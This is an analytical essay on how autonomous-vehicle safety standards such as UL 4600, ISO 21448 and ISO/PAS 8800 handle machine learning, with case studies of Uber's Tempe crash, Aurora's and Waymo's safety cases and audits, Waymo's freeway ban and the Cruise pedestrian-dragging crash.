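Obstacles vary without limit, so testers have to sort images into groups and test a few from each. This works only if the network treats all the images in a group alike, and networks often group images differently from people. Peleska and colleagues instead derive the groups from the internal structure of the trained network. Their method is more convincing than sorting images by eye, but retraining may change the groups, and then the testers have to start again. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska acknowledge that their tests take considerable effort, and that engineers have to repeat them if the network misses too many obstacles and needs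 retraining.

UL 4600 doesn't specify a permitted error rate, so Peleska and colleagues took one from railway practice, which allows at most one missed obstacle per 10 million hours of operation. No single detector comes close to meeting that limit, so their design pairs two channels that recognise obstacles in different ways and combines three such pairs.

The calculation depends heavily on whether the channels make independent mistakes. If each of two channels misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 (an invented rate) and the misses are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in a million. If one in ten of those misses has a cause that affects both channels, such as fog, both miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Peleska and colleagues include a statistical test for independence.

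One paper concludes that a low-speed freight train could meet the target with cameras alone. It sets the limit at 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. It also concludes that driverless high-speed passenger trains are infeasible for now.

This is good evidence that engineers can apply UL 4600's perception clauses to a real design problem. But the clauses are easier to apply on a railway than on a street. The signalling system keeps other trains away, almost anything else on the track is a reason to brake, and deciding what to do next is simple enough for conventional software. The permitted error rate also came from the railways' experience, and developers of driverless cars have no equivalent.

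### Two pages on training in ISO 21448

The 2019 text of ISO 21448 mentions machine learning in its introduction as one reason a system might fail to understand a situation. Most of the detail is in Annex G, which has two pages on off-line training (training that finishes before the software goes into the car).

Annex G of ISO 21448 is guidance, so a company could ignore it and still claim to comply with the standard. The binding objectives in the main clauses apply to the whole function. They do not require a false-negative rate for a learned component, but UL 4600 does.

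The process in the annex starts with data from test tracks, simulation and ordinary driving. Annotators mark the features the network should learn, such as cars, motorcycles and the edges of the road, and someone may check their work. After training, engineers test the network on the training data against limits such as maximum false-negative and false-positive rates. If it fails, they collect more data or change the training.

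A network can pass this first test by learning coincidences in the training data, such as the link between yellow and road signs. ISO 21448 therefore suggests testing the network again on a database that the company has collected and annotated separately. It cites a 2017 paper by Koopman and Wagner for this concern, so the two standards drew on some of the same ideas about machine learning from the start.

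The advice to collect the second database separately is good, because a company that splits one set of recordings at random may put nearly identical video frames in both halves. The network can then do well partly by memorizing them.

The annex does not address what happens to the second database after a failed test. If engineers study the failures and retrain the network to avoid them, the database is no longer independent. Using new recordings for each test would not fully solve this. Suppose the company requires the detector to find 3,000 pedestrians in a row, to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. A detector with a miss rate just over 1 in 1,000 would still pass about 5% of the time. If the company trains 20 versions of that quality and tests each on new recordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The result is meaningful only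 if the company reports how many versions it tried.

ISO 21448 also recommends that engineers examine each step of data collection and annotation for ways it could introduce bias. For example, they might ask whether the drivers, routes and test vehicles were varied enough. This is a standard manufacturing technique called process failure modes and effects analysis.

The 2022 edition appears to go further. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving truck company Torc, it now requires developers to identify potential functional insufficiencies in the "specification of machine learning" and in the data. An annex describes the need to analyse the training process. Torc proposes its own version of failure modes and effects analysis for machine learning.

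### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO published the 172-page *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024, after an eight-week vote. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning.

Under its chapter on data, which is about 15 pages long, a dataset now goes through much the same stages as a physical part, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance, along with its own safety analysis. Other chapters cover how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, test it and argue that it is safe. Another section, which has no equivalent in the 2019 annex or the older standard for faults, covers retraining, revalidating and reapproving a component already in service.

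The main chapters contain general requirements as well as objectives, so a company that claims to conform must now follow much more of the material on machine learning. ISO says the document covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. This generality should keep the text from becoming outdated quickly, but it also limits how much the text can help a company whose whole product is a deep neural network.

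*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study, shows how the documents fit together for a simple learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 still covers, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned component. They don't need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors, whereas a pedestrian detector needs all three documents.

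ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on quantitative targets and choosing thresholds, but the developer has to supply the numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to provide that breakdown, but the paper argues that they do not for Level 3 systems.

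An invented example shows why the breakdown is difficult. A company decides to tolerate one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million km, and its cars have to avoid a pedestrian once every 1,000 km. At most one of the 100,000 encounters in 100 million km may therefore end in a collision. The cars also have a lidar system that brakes for any solid object. If it prevents 99% of the collisions that would follow when the detector misses a pedestrian, the detector may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If it prevents only 90%, the detector may miss only 1 in 10,000.

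So the permitted error rate for the detector depends on how well another component works in the situations where the detector fails. Engineers working only on the detector can't determine that, however carefully they follow ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the complete automated driving system, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which proposes a way to build a safety argument from a vehicle's requirements, cites both. Both documents were still provisional in 2025, as ISO can publish a technical specification or a PAS before its members are ready to agree on a full standard.

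Companies may also need general AI standards on subjects such as data quality and controllability. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists these standards in a survey. ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change, because ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication.

### One network from camera to driving plan

Most of these requirements assume that a car has separate components for perception and planning. In an end-to-end design, one large network takes in sensor data and produces either a driving plan or steering and braking commands. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) left such designs out of its survey of safety methods because people can see what each component of a modular design is responsible for, and because modular designs were more common at the time.

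UL 4600 requires no particular design, but clause 8.4.1 is hard to apply to an end-to-end network. Engineers count false negatives by comparing the objects the system reports with the objects that were there, and an end-to-end network may not report any. Its developer could argue that the clause doesn't apply, but an assessor should be reluctant to accept this, since the car can still fail to react to a pedestrian.

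The 2019 text of ISO 21448 has separate clauses on testing the sensors, the decision algorithm, the actuators and the integrated system. With an end-to-end design, engineers can still test the sensors, the brakes and the complete car, but they cannot test the decision algorithm by giving it a list of nearby objects and checking what it decides. They have to give it realistic sensor data, which is much harder to simulate.

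Developers can still look for triggering conditions. If a car brakes at every metal bridge, a test driver will notice however the software works. Finding the functional insufficiency that causes the braking is harder. In a modular car, engineers can check whether the detector reported a truck that wasn't there or the planner overreacted to a correct report. In an end-to-end car, they may not be able to tell whether the network mistook the bridge for a truck or learned from human drivers to slow down there. Fixing the problem also means retraining the whole network, which calls every earlier test result into question.

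Losing the separate components also increases the amount of testing needed. In the lidar brake example, the modular company could test its detector on about 3,000 pedestrians and its lidar brake on about 300 people the detector had missed, as long as neither test produced a failure. A company with a single network and no second system has to show directly that at most 1 encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. That takes about 300,000 encounters without a collision, or 300 million km of ordinary driving.

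The comparison is a little unfair to the end-to-end design. The 300 missed people have to resemble those the detector will miss on the road, and fog or glare may affect both systems at once. Splitting the system up replaces a large amount of driving with an argument about how its parts fail together, but engineers can at least examine that argument and try to refute it before launch.

In a modular system with many learned components, engineers have to fill in and check the argument templates for those components by hand. Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that this may not scale to large systems. An end-to-end developer needs an argument for only one learned component, but that argument has to cover everything the car does.

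Developers might be able to recover some of the missing structure. Ellis and colleagues mention that interpretability techniques, which researchers use to work out what happens inside a network, might allow developers to divide an end-to-end network into sub-components. Developers could also train the network to output a list of surrounding objects along with its plan. Engineers could then calculate a false-negative rate for the list, but they would have to show that the plan depends on the listed objects. Otherwise the network might list a pedestrian correctly and still output a path through the pedestrian's position.

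Another remedy is to use statistical methods that don't depend on the system's design. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that its methods largely apply whatever the underlying technology, although engineers must take extra care that a learned system has not simply fitted its test data. In principle, this approach suits an end-to-end network well, but the developer still needs enough data to measure very rare failures and may have to start collecting it again after each retraining.

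*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined the hazard of delayed steering when language models are used as vehicle components, and found the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that engineers need a new discipline, combining machine learning and systems engineering, to put learned components into physical systems safely.

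The most practical remedy is probably one that predates all of these documents. In his 2018 slides, Koopman proposed dividing a system into a "doer" and a "checker". The doer can be a learned system that nobody fully trusts. The checker is conventional software that computes a simplified, cautious set of safe states and stops or restricts the car when the doer is about to take it outside that set. The checker is fully responsible for safety, so engineers apply the strictest requirements to it and can apply looser ones to the doer.

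With this design, a company could retrain its end-to-end network without redoing the whole safety argument. But a checker that stops the car for pedestrians has to locate them, and on a city street that probably requires a learned detector. The company would then have to build the separate perception component it had hoped to avoid, and clause 8.4.1 would apply to that component as written.

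## How developers have used the standards: Uber, Aurora and Waymo

Uber helped write UL 4600, and Aurora later took over Uber's self-driving unit and its approach to safety. Waymo stayed off the UL 4600 panel and developed its own method. None of the three has published a full safety case with its evidence, so outsiders have to judge what each company took from the standards by its papers, auditors' statements and road record.

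### Uber after the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering calls it the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at roughly 70 km/h. A car at that speed stops in about 41 metres, assuming a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared. But Uber's software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier path, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber's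 engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but held off braking for another second because Uber had added a delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms.

Uber relied on a safety operator to cover such gaps, but the operator had been looking at a phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

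No part of the car had failed, so this was the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses. In the standard's terms, the software's trouble with people outside crosswalks was a functional insufficiency, and a woman pushing a bicycle across an open road was the triggering condition. The one-second delay was meant to reduce false alarms, which are the subject of ISO's worked example on emergency braking. The Tempe crash shows the danger of weighing false alarms without also considering missed pedestrians.

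UL 4600, which UL began discussing a month after the crash, would have covered the software's part in it. The standard excludes supervised test driving, so it would not have covered the operator's part, which investigators considered the probable cause.

In June 2019 Uber described its plans to other developers at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kenner (2019), who directed product safety engineering at Uber's self-driving unit, listed "inconsistent approaches to safety" and technology that was outpacing standards among the field's problems. Uber wanted its cars to be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and was writing a safety case to show that they were.

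Three weeks later Uber published its Safety Case Framework under a licence that let anyone reuse it. Such a framework is a tree of claims without the supporting evidence. Uber did not claim that it conformed to UL 4600, which was still a draft. Comparing the two documents clause by clause can show whether the framework has a claim for each of the standard's topics, but not whether Uber could have supported those claims. For example, a framework could match the standard on one topic by including the claim "the car detects pedestrians outside crosswalks", even if the car did not detect them.

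Uber may have influenced UL 4600 more than the standard influenced Uber. Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that when UL started work on the standard, Uber had "a lot to contribute" because it had been working on the problem for some time. He also thought that nobody could design a vehicle from UL 4600 and that it was useful mainly for organizing an argument.

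Uber's sale of the unit to Aurora closed in January 2021. The unit had never run a driverless service, so there is no operating record from which to judge whether its framework would have made one safe.

### Aurora's framework

Aurora kept most of the structure, and its framework has the same five principles as Kenner's slides. Beuse, Aurora's head of safety, told Congress that he had previously led the safety team at Uber's unit. When Aurora released the framework, it said it was the only developer then operating that had shared one publicly.

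*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains how Aurora uses its safety case framework, which contains every claim the company thinks it might need. For each use, engineers build a safety case by selecting the claims that apply and collecting evidence for them. A truck with an operator on board needs claims about how Aurora hires, trains and monitors operators. For a truck with nobody on board, the engineers drop those claims and add others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop when it detects a fault.

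Aurora had to write the claims about operators itself because UL 4600 left them out. Beuse and Lieu call this the most notable gap in a standard they otherwise found comprehensive. Other documents cover some of what it omits, including a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing safety operators from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group under SAE.

One of the framework's claims is that Aurora continually reviews the prevailing standards and documents how far it follows them. Aurora deliberately left the standards unnamed so that it can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This makes sense, since ISO replaced its first version of 21448 after three and a half years. But the claim would still be true if Aurora studied UL 4600, rejected half of it and recorded the decision, so outsiders can't infer from the claim that Aurora conforms to the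 standard.

Aurora's public statements are similarly careful. *Out on the road* (2021) lists UL 4600 as one of eight standards efforts the company was taking part in, and says the framework is "informed by" such standards. *Welcome to Safety Case 101* mentions UL 4600 as one of several standards that use the term "safety case".

Aurora has made more visible use of ISO 21448. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company draws on the standard to analyse the truck's behaviour and sorts scenarios into the same four areas. Icy roads are known and unsafe, so Aurora doesn't send driverless trucks out on them. Its example of an unknown unsafe scenario is a truck ahead carrying windmill blades, if the developer had never considered that possibility. Its example of an unknown scenario that the truck would probably handle is a helicopter landing on the highway, which the truck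 would track as a generic object and drive around. These examples also show an awkward feature of the method, since a scenario is no longer unknown once somebody writes it down.

Aurora tries to cover rare scenarios by staging and simulating them. Its vehicles had not encountered anyone lying in a traffic lane on public roads, so the company staged the situation on a test track to collect training data. It also simulated fatal crashes that occurred on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022 and involved human-driven heavy trucks. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the truck that started the collision, and it avoided all 29 in simulation. The result is encouraging, but recreating crashes caused by human drivers can't reveal the system's own mistakes, such as disregarding a pedestrian's earlier path whenever it reclassifies her.

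The 2025 report also states that Aurora has internally assessed its conformance to standards and best practices from several organisations. The report names SAE, AVSC, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and a trucking safety alliance, but not UL or ISO.

### An outside audit of Aurora

Aurora published that report shortly before its launch in Texas (James, 2025, *Aurora publishes driverless safety report ahead of commercial launch*). It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston that spring, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

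In early 2026, while Aurora was expanding its driverless network, it hired Edge Case to review its safety case. In a three-month audit, Edge Case checked the structure of the whole case and the support for a sample of its claims against UL 4600, ISO 26262, an AVSC document and the federal government's list of safety elements. In June 2026, Edge Case announced that the safety case was well structured, actively maintained and "substantively aligned with industry best practices".

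This is the strongest public evidence that a developer with driverless vehicles on the road has made serious use of UL 4600. Edge Case chose what to examine and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff.

But Edge Case has ties to both the standard and Aurora. It helped UL draft the standard, Aurora paid for the audit, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he does not choose projects or influence reports. Even so, if Edge Case had found serious fault with Aurora, it would have been criticising a client run by one of its own directors.

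Sampling also limits what the audit could find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety case has 1,000 claims, 20 of them poorly supported, and an auditor checks 50 at random. The auditor has about a 35% chance of missing all 20. An experienced auditor would do better by choosing the claims most likely to be weak. Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the sample size or mention any weak claims, and "aligned" is a looser word than "conforms".

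Beuse and Lieu argued in 2023 against making safety cases compulsory, because companies would then treat them as box-ticking and write them to satisfy an enforcer. Something similar went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case. They wanted every developer to share its safety case openly instead. Aurora has shared more than most developers, but it has mainly published claims and a description of its methods, not the hundreds of pieces of evidence that would let readers check those claims.

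### What Waymo took and what it left

Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project and had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by September 2020, 74,000 of them without a human driver, so it needed an outside list of hazards less than a new company did. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the company's analyses as "consistent with, but not dependent on" the principles of ISO 21448. That was reasonable in 2020, when the standard still mainly covered driver assistance. Waymo also considered ISO 26262 an imperfect fit, because analyzing each part separately can miss hazards that arise from how the parts interact.

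By 2023 Waymo was borrowing more from the standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how the company builds its safety case, and many of the main ideas come from the standards.

| Part of Waymo's approach | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The definition of a safety case | UL 4600 |
| The overall goal, absence of unreasonable risk | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, among others |
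| Acceptance criteria and validation targets | ISO 21448 |
| The chain of events from triggering condition to harm | Adapted from ISO 21448 and two standards on malfunctions |
| A column stating the limits of each argument | A suggestion in UL 4600 |
| A column of rejected alternatives | The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument |
| Five dimensions for sorting acceptance criteria | Waymo |
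| A test of how credible the safety case is | Waymo |

Waymo added the two columns in response to Leveson's warning about confirmation bias. An engineer who claims that a test is good enough also has to record what it doesn't cover, which alternatives the company rejected, and why it rejected them.

Waymo tests collision avoidance by putting its software into situations in which another road user does something surprising. It compares the result with a model of a sober human driver who is always looking at the danger. The acceptance criterion is that the software does at least comparably well in each group of scenarios and for each group of road users. The safety case then needs one argument that this criterion is reasonable and another that the evidence for meeting it is credible.

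Setting the criterion by group partly answers Koopman and Widen's objection to net risk, since good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. But the test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so Waymo has to use other methods for cases where its own car does something surprising.

Favarò and colleagues treat UL 4600 as a minimum set of topics and don't claim that Waymo conforms to it. They built their safety case from the bottom up by turning the tests Waymo already used into claims. This avoids a risk of starting with an ideal argument, which is that the company may end up describing work nobody does. But a safety case assembled from existing tests will tend to have the same gaps as the tests. Checking it against UL 4600's lists would be an easy way to look for those gaps, and Waymo may well have done so privately.

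At Waymo, a team that did not develop the tests writes the safety case, the owners of each test check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. UL 4600 allows internal assessors, so this process might meet its rules on independence.

Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new city, vehicle or major software update is ready. In the accompanying article, *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo wrote that there was still "no consensus across the industry" on how companies should build the case for deployment, even though UL 4600 had been available for five years and was in its third edition. Waymo has an interest in presenting its own method as the model, but it also had more driverless experience than anyone else, so its remark counts against any claim that UL 4600 had settled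 the matter.

### Fewer injuries, and a freeway ban

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's latest analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

To compare Waymo with human drivers, analysts divide its injury crashes by its miles and set the result beside the human rate in the same areas. Most of the difficulty is in calculating the human rate. Both sets of crashes have to meet the same definition, as slides by Waymo's Victor emphasise, and the human miles have to come from similar roads. In 2020, Waymo warned that it was very hard to derive a meaningful comparison from the available data. Companies have to report even minor robotaxi crashes, but many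 human drivers never report theirs to the police, so analysts have to adjust for the missing ones.

The size of the reduction also depends on which crashes are counted. Victor's slides give results from 2023, when Waymo had driven far fewer miles. The reduction was 85% for crashes that caused an injury but 57% for all crashes reported to the police.

A hypothetical benchmark illustrates how reliable the newer figure is. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo, with an 82% reduction, would have about 194. Chance could easily move that number by 28 either way, so the reduction could be anywhere from 79% to 85%. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the true reduction would be 64%. An error in the benchmark could therefore change the result much more than chance could, but the benchmark would have to be more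 than five times too high to erase Waymo's advantage.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about three over that distance. The total can also hide differences between groups, though Waymo has published some figures for separate groups. In 2025 it reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to ULSE (UL Standards & Engagement).

There is more reason to worry about the safety of road workers. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that, separately, a car on Interstate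 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and that video of the incident went viral. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but continued to drive on city streets. The company said that no injuries or collisions had resulted.

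The ban and the 82% figure are compatible. A car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes, however close it comes to a worker. In UL 4600's terms, injury crashes are a lagging indicator and entries into work zones are a leading one. The injury record also comes mostly from driving off freeways, since freeways were open in only a few of Waymo's areas.

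The history of the problem is more troubling than the incidents themselves. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones before, and after incidents on 18 May the department restricted the service and Waymo took corrective steps. So by November this was a known unsafe scenario, which ISO 21448 expects a developer to fix or avoid and then retest. But after Waymo resumed the service, its cars entered construction zones again, so either the fix or the test of the fix wasn't good enough.

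Following UL 4600 fully might not have prevented this. The standard's lists cover road works, and a conforming developer would have needed to argue that the repair had worked, but it would have written that argument itself. An indicator that counted entries into closed lanes would have shown the failure quickly. Waymo monitors its cars in service and may have had such an indicator, but the public learned of the problem from videos and a regulator.

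### Informed, conforming or assessed

Developers describe their relation to a standard in three main ways. Some say they are "informed by" UL 4600, meaning that they have read it and used some of it, which is almost impossible to disprove. Others say they conform, meaning that they have met all of the standard's requirements. Others cite an outside assessment, whose value depends on what the assessor checked and against which document.

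Aurora and Waymo have announced several outside audits between them.

| Announced | Company | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aurora | TÜV SÜD | How the company manages safety | An AVSC report |
| December 2024 | Waymo | TÜV SÜD | Its work with police and fire crews | Industry best practices |
| November 2025 | Waymo | TÜV SÜD | How it manages its safety case, and its remote assistance | AVSC best practices and ISO 15026-2 |
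| June 2026 | Aurora | Edge Case | The structure of its safety case and a sample of claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC and others |

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, spent two months auditing Aurora, reviewing documents and interviewing staff from the chief executive to randomly chosen employees. Its first review for Waymo, in 2024, covered only the programme for emergency crews. The later audit covered how Waymo creates the claims in its safety case, finds evidence for them and keeps the case up to date.

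That audit assessed Waymo's safety case programme against an AVSC best practice and a general ISO standard on how to structure such arguments, which Waymo (2025) described as the leading standards for assessing a safety case. Waymo has the most driverless miles of any company, and the audit did not use UL 4600. There may have been good technical reasons for this, since the AVSC document is newer and deals specifically with assessment. But AVSC is an industry consortium, whereas the UL panel included a consumer group, an insurer and government officials.

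The audits also mostly examined procedures. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has an orderly process for finding evidence for each claim without judging whether its cars will stay out of closed lanes. A year after TÜV SÜD's favourable findings, Waymo cars drove into closed lanes.

### How far the standards have spread

Among other developers, safety cases are more common than explicit conformance to UL 4600. Motional, a robotaxi company, has a section on its safety case in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026). Torc is building a safety case for its driverless trucks and was the first commercial partner for Guardian, an Edge Case product. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says that safety cases have become a best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL published the standard.

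Wagner and Carlan wrote the paper at Edge Case Research, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. They don't show that UL 4600 caused the change. Uber's framework came before the standard, and Waymo already had most of the tests it later organised into a safety case. UL 4600 probably helped by giving developers a shared definition and a reference they could cite to managers and customers.

ULSE makes the more modest claim that companies may use UL 4600 as guidance and not as a certification programme. It gives Waymo and Aurora as examples because both cite the standard in their publications. Aurora's citation is the passing mention in *Welcome to Safety Case 101*. Waymo's is more substantial, but it consists only of a definition, some terms and a few suggestions. Edge Case's audit of Aurora would have been a better example, because it is much stronger evidence of use than either citation.

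It is harder for outsiders to see how ISO 21448 is used because suppliers do much of the work. Certification companies offer to assess a supplier's development process against the standard. A certificate can show that a lidar maker looks for triggering conditions systematically, but not that its lidar is good enough for a particular robotaxi, because that depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives.

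Engineers working on higher levels of automation also tend to combine the standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), an SAE paper, describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083. If this is typical, a developer may use all four without treating any of them as the test of whether its vehicle is safe.

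### Why nobody can count the conforming vehicles

Nobody publishes a count of vehicles that conform to UL 4600, and one would be hard to produce. UL doesn't issue certificates for the standard, and companies can keep their assessments private, which those that fail have good reason to do. ISO doesn't certify products either.

It is also unclear what to count, because conformance applies to a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment, not to a model of car. Aurora keeps separate safety cases for different vehicles and for trucks with and without operators, and must update each one as the software changes. The same truck could therefore have a conforming safety case between Dallas and Houston but none in Arizona. Two companies might also use different editions of the standard.

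Readers could learn little about safety even from an accurate count because, as Koopman and Widen point out, UL 4600 lets each developer define "safe". It would still be useful to know which companies had let an outsider check their work against the standard and what the outsider had criticised. Companies could publish this without revealing their software.

### What Waymo's record says about the standards

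Waymo has a low injury rate, although it has no seat on the UL panel and does not claim to conform to UL 4600. Unless it conforms privately, its record suggests that a robotaxi can be safe without conforming to the standard.

Waymo's example is weak evidence that the standards are unnecessary. Waymo uses a safety case as UL 4600 defines it, sets acceptance criteria as ISO 21448 describes, and monitors its cars after launch, as both standards recommend. It rejected the standards as a complete method but agreed with much of their content. The company also had a decade of testing and a very wealthy owner before either standard existed. A start-up with 20 engineers might need UL 4600's lists far more than Waymo did.

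The record also doesn't show that the standards work. Waymo had developed most of its tests by October 2020, six months after UL published the first edition, and it describes its safety case as a translation of processes it already had. If the same tests would have kept the cars as safe without the new paperwork, the standards deserve little credit for the 82%. They may deserve more credit for what Waymo now discloses, because a company that has to explain its reasoning to an assessor can more easily explain it to everyone else.

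A proper test of UL 4600 would compare developers that follow it closely with developers that don't, on similar roads and over long distances. Uber's self-driving unit closed before it had a driverless record. Aurora is the best candidate for a developer that follows the standard closely, but its trucks drive mainly on Texas highways and have driven far fewer miles without a driver than Waymo's robotaxis. Comparing the two would mostly measure the difference between highways and city streets.

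## The Cruise crash of October 2023

The evidence on Cruise differs from that on Waymo and Aurora because a serious crash led the company to release unusually detailed information about how its cars worked. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco since September 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

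Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024), a research center at Stanford's law school, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Still, some of Exponent's findings are quite damaging to Cruise.

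### The crash, second by second

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan. Both cars set off when the light turned green. The table combines Exponent's measurements with the timeline Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled from the two reports. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
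| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from about 9 to 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
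| +1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| +5.8 | The software notices that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders a stop |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian.

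### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. It sent its first braking command half a second later and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, but the comparison is closer than that suggests. A driver at night needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and just over 1 second to brake to a stop from that speed, which adds up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. That total doesn't settle whether the car would have reached her, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a constant speed. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. A driver who reacted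 in 2 seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and 4.5 metres while braking, and would have stopped nearly 3 metres short of that point. A driver who took 3 seconds to react would have hit her before braking.

Exponent's summary also says the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that braking two seconds after that collision would have been enough.

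Koopman looks further back, to when the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane. It did so because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, so it did not consider that the Nissan might hit her.

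Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" to describe the idea that the car should have kept track of the pedestrian. In a blog post, *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Injuries* (2023), Koopman wrote that expecting a robotaxi to predict the first collision was "asking a lot". He thought it should have stopped anyway, because nobody can predict where a person will land after being hit. But in later slides, Koopman (2024) called the first collision "readily predictable".

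Koopman has the better argument, since the software already had both paths and slowing down for a few seconds would have had little downside. However, pedestrians and cars in neighbouring lanes come close to each other all the time in a city. A robotaxi that braked each time would cause some rear-end collisions, and the public record doesn't show how many false alarms a more cautious rule would have produced.

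### Why it drove on

The dragging is much less disputed. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

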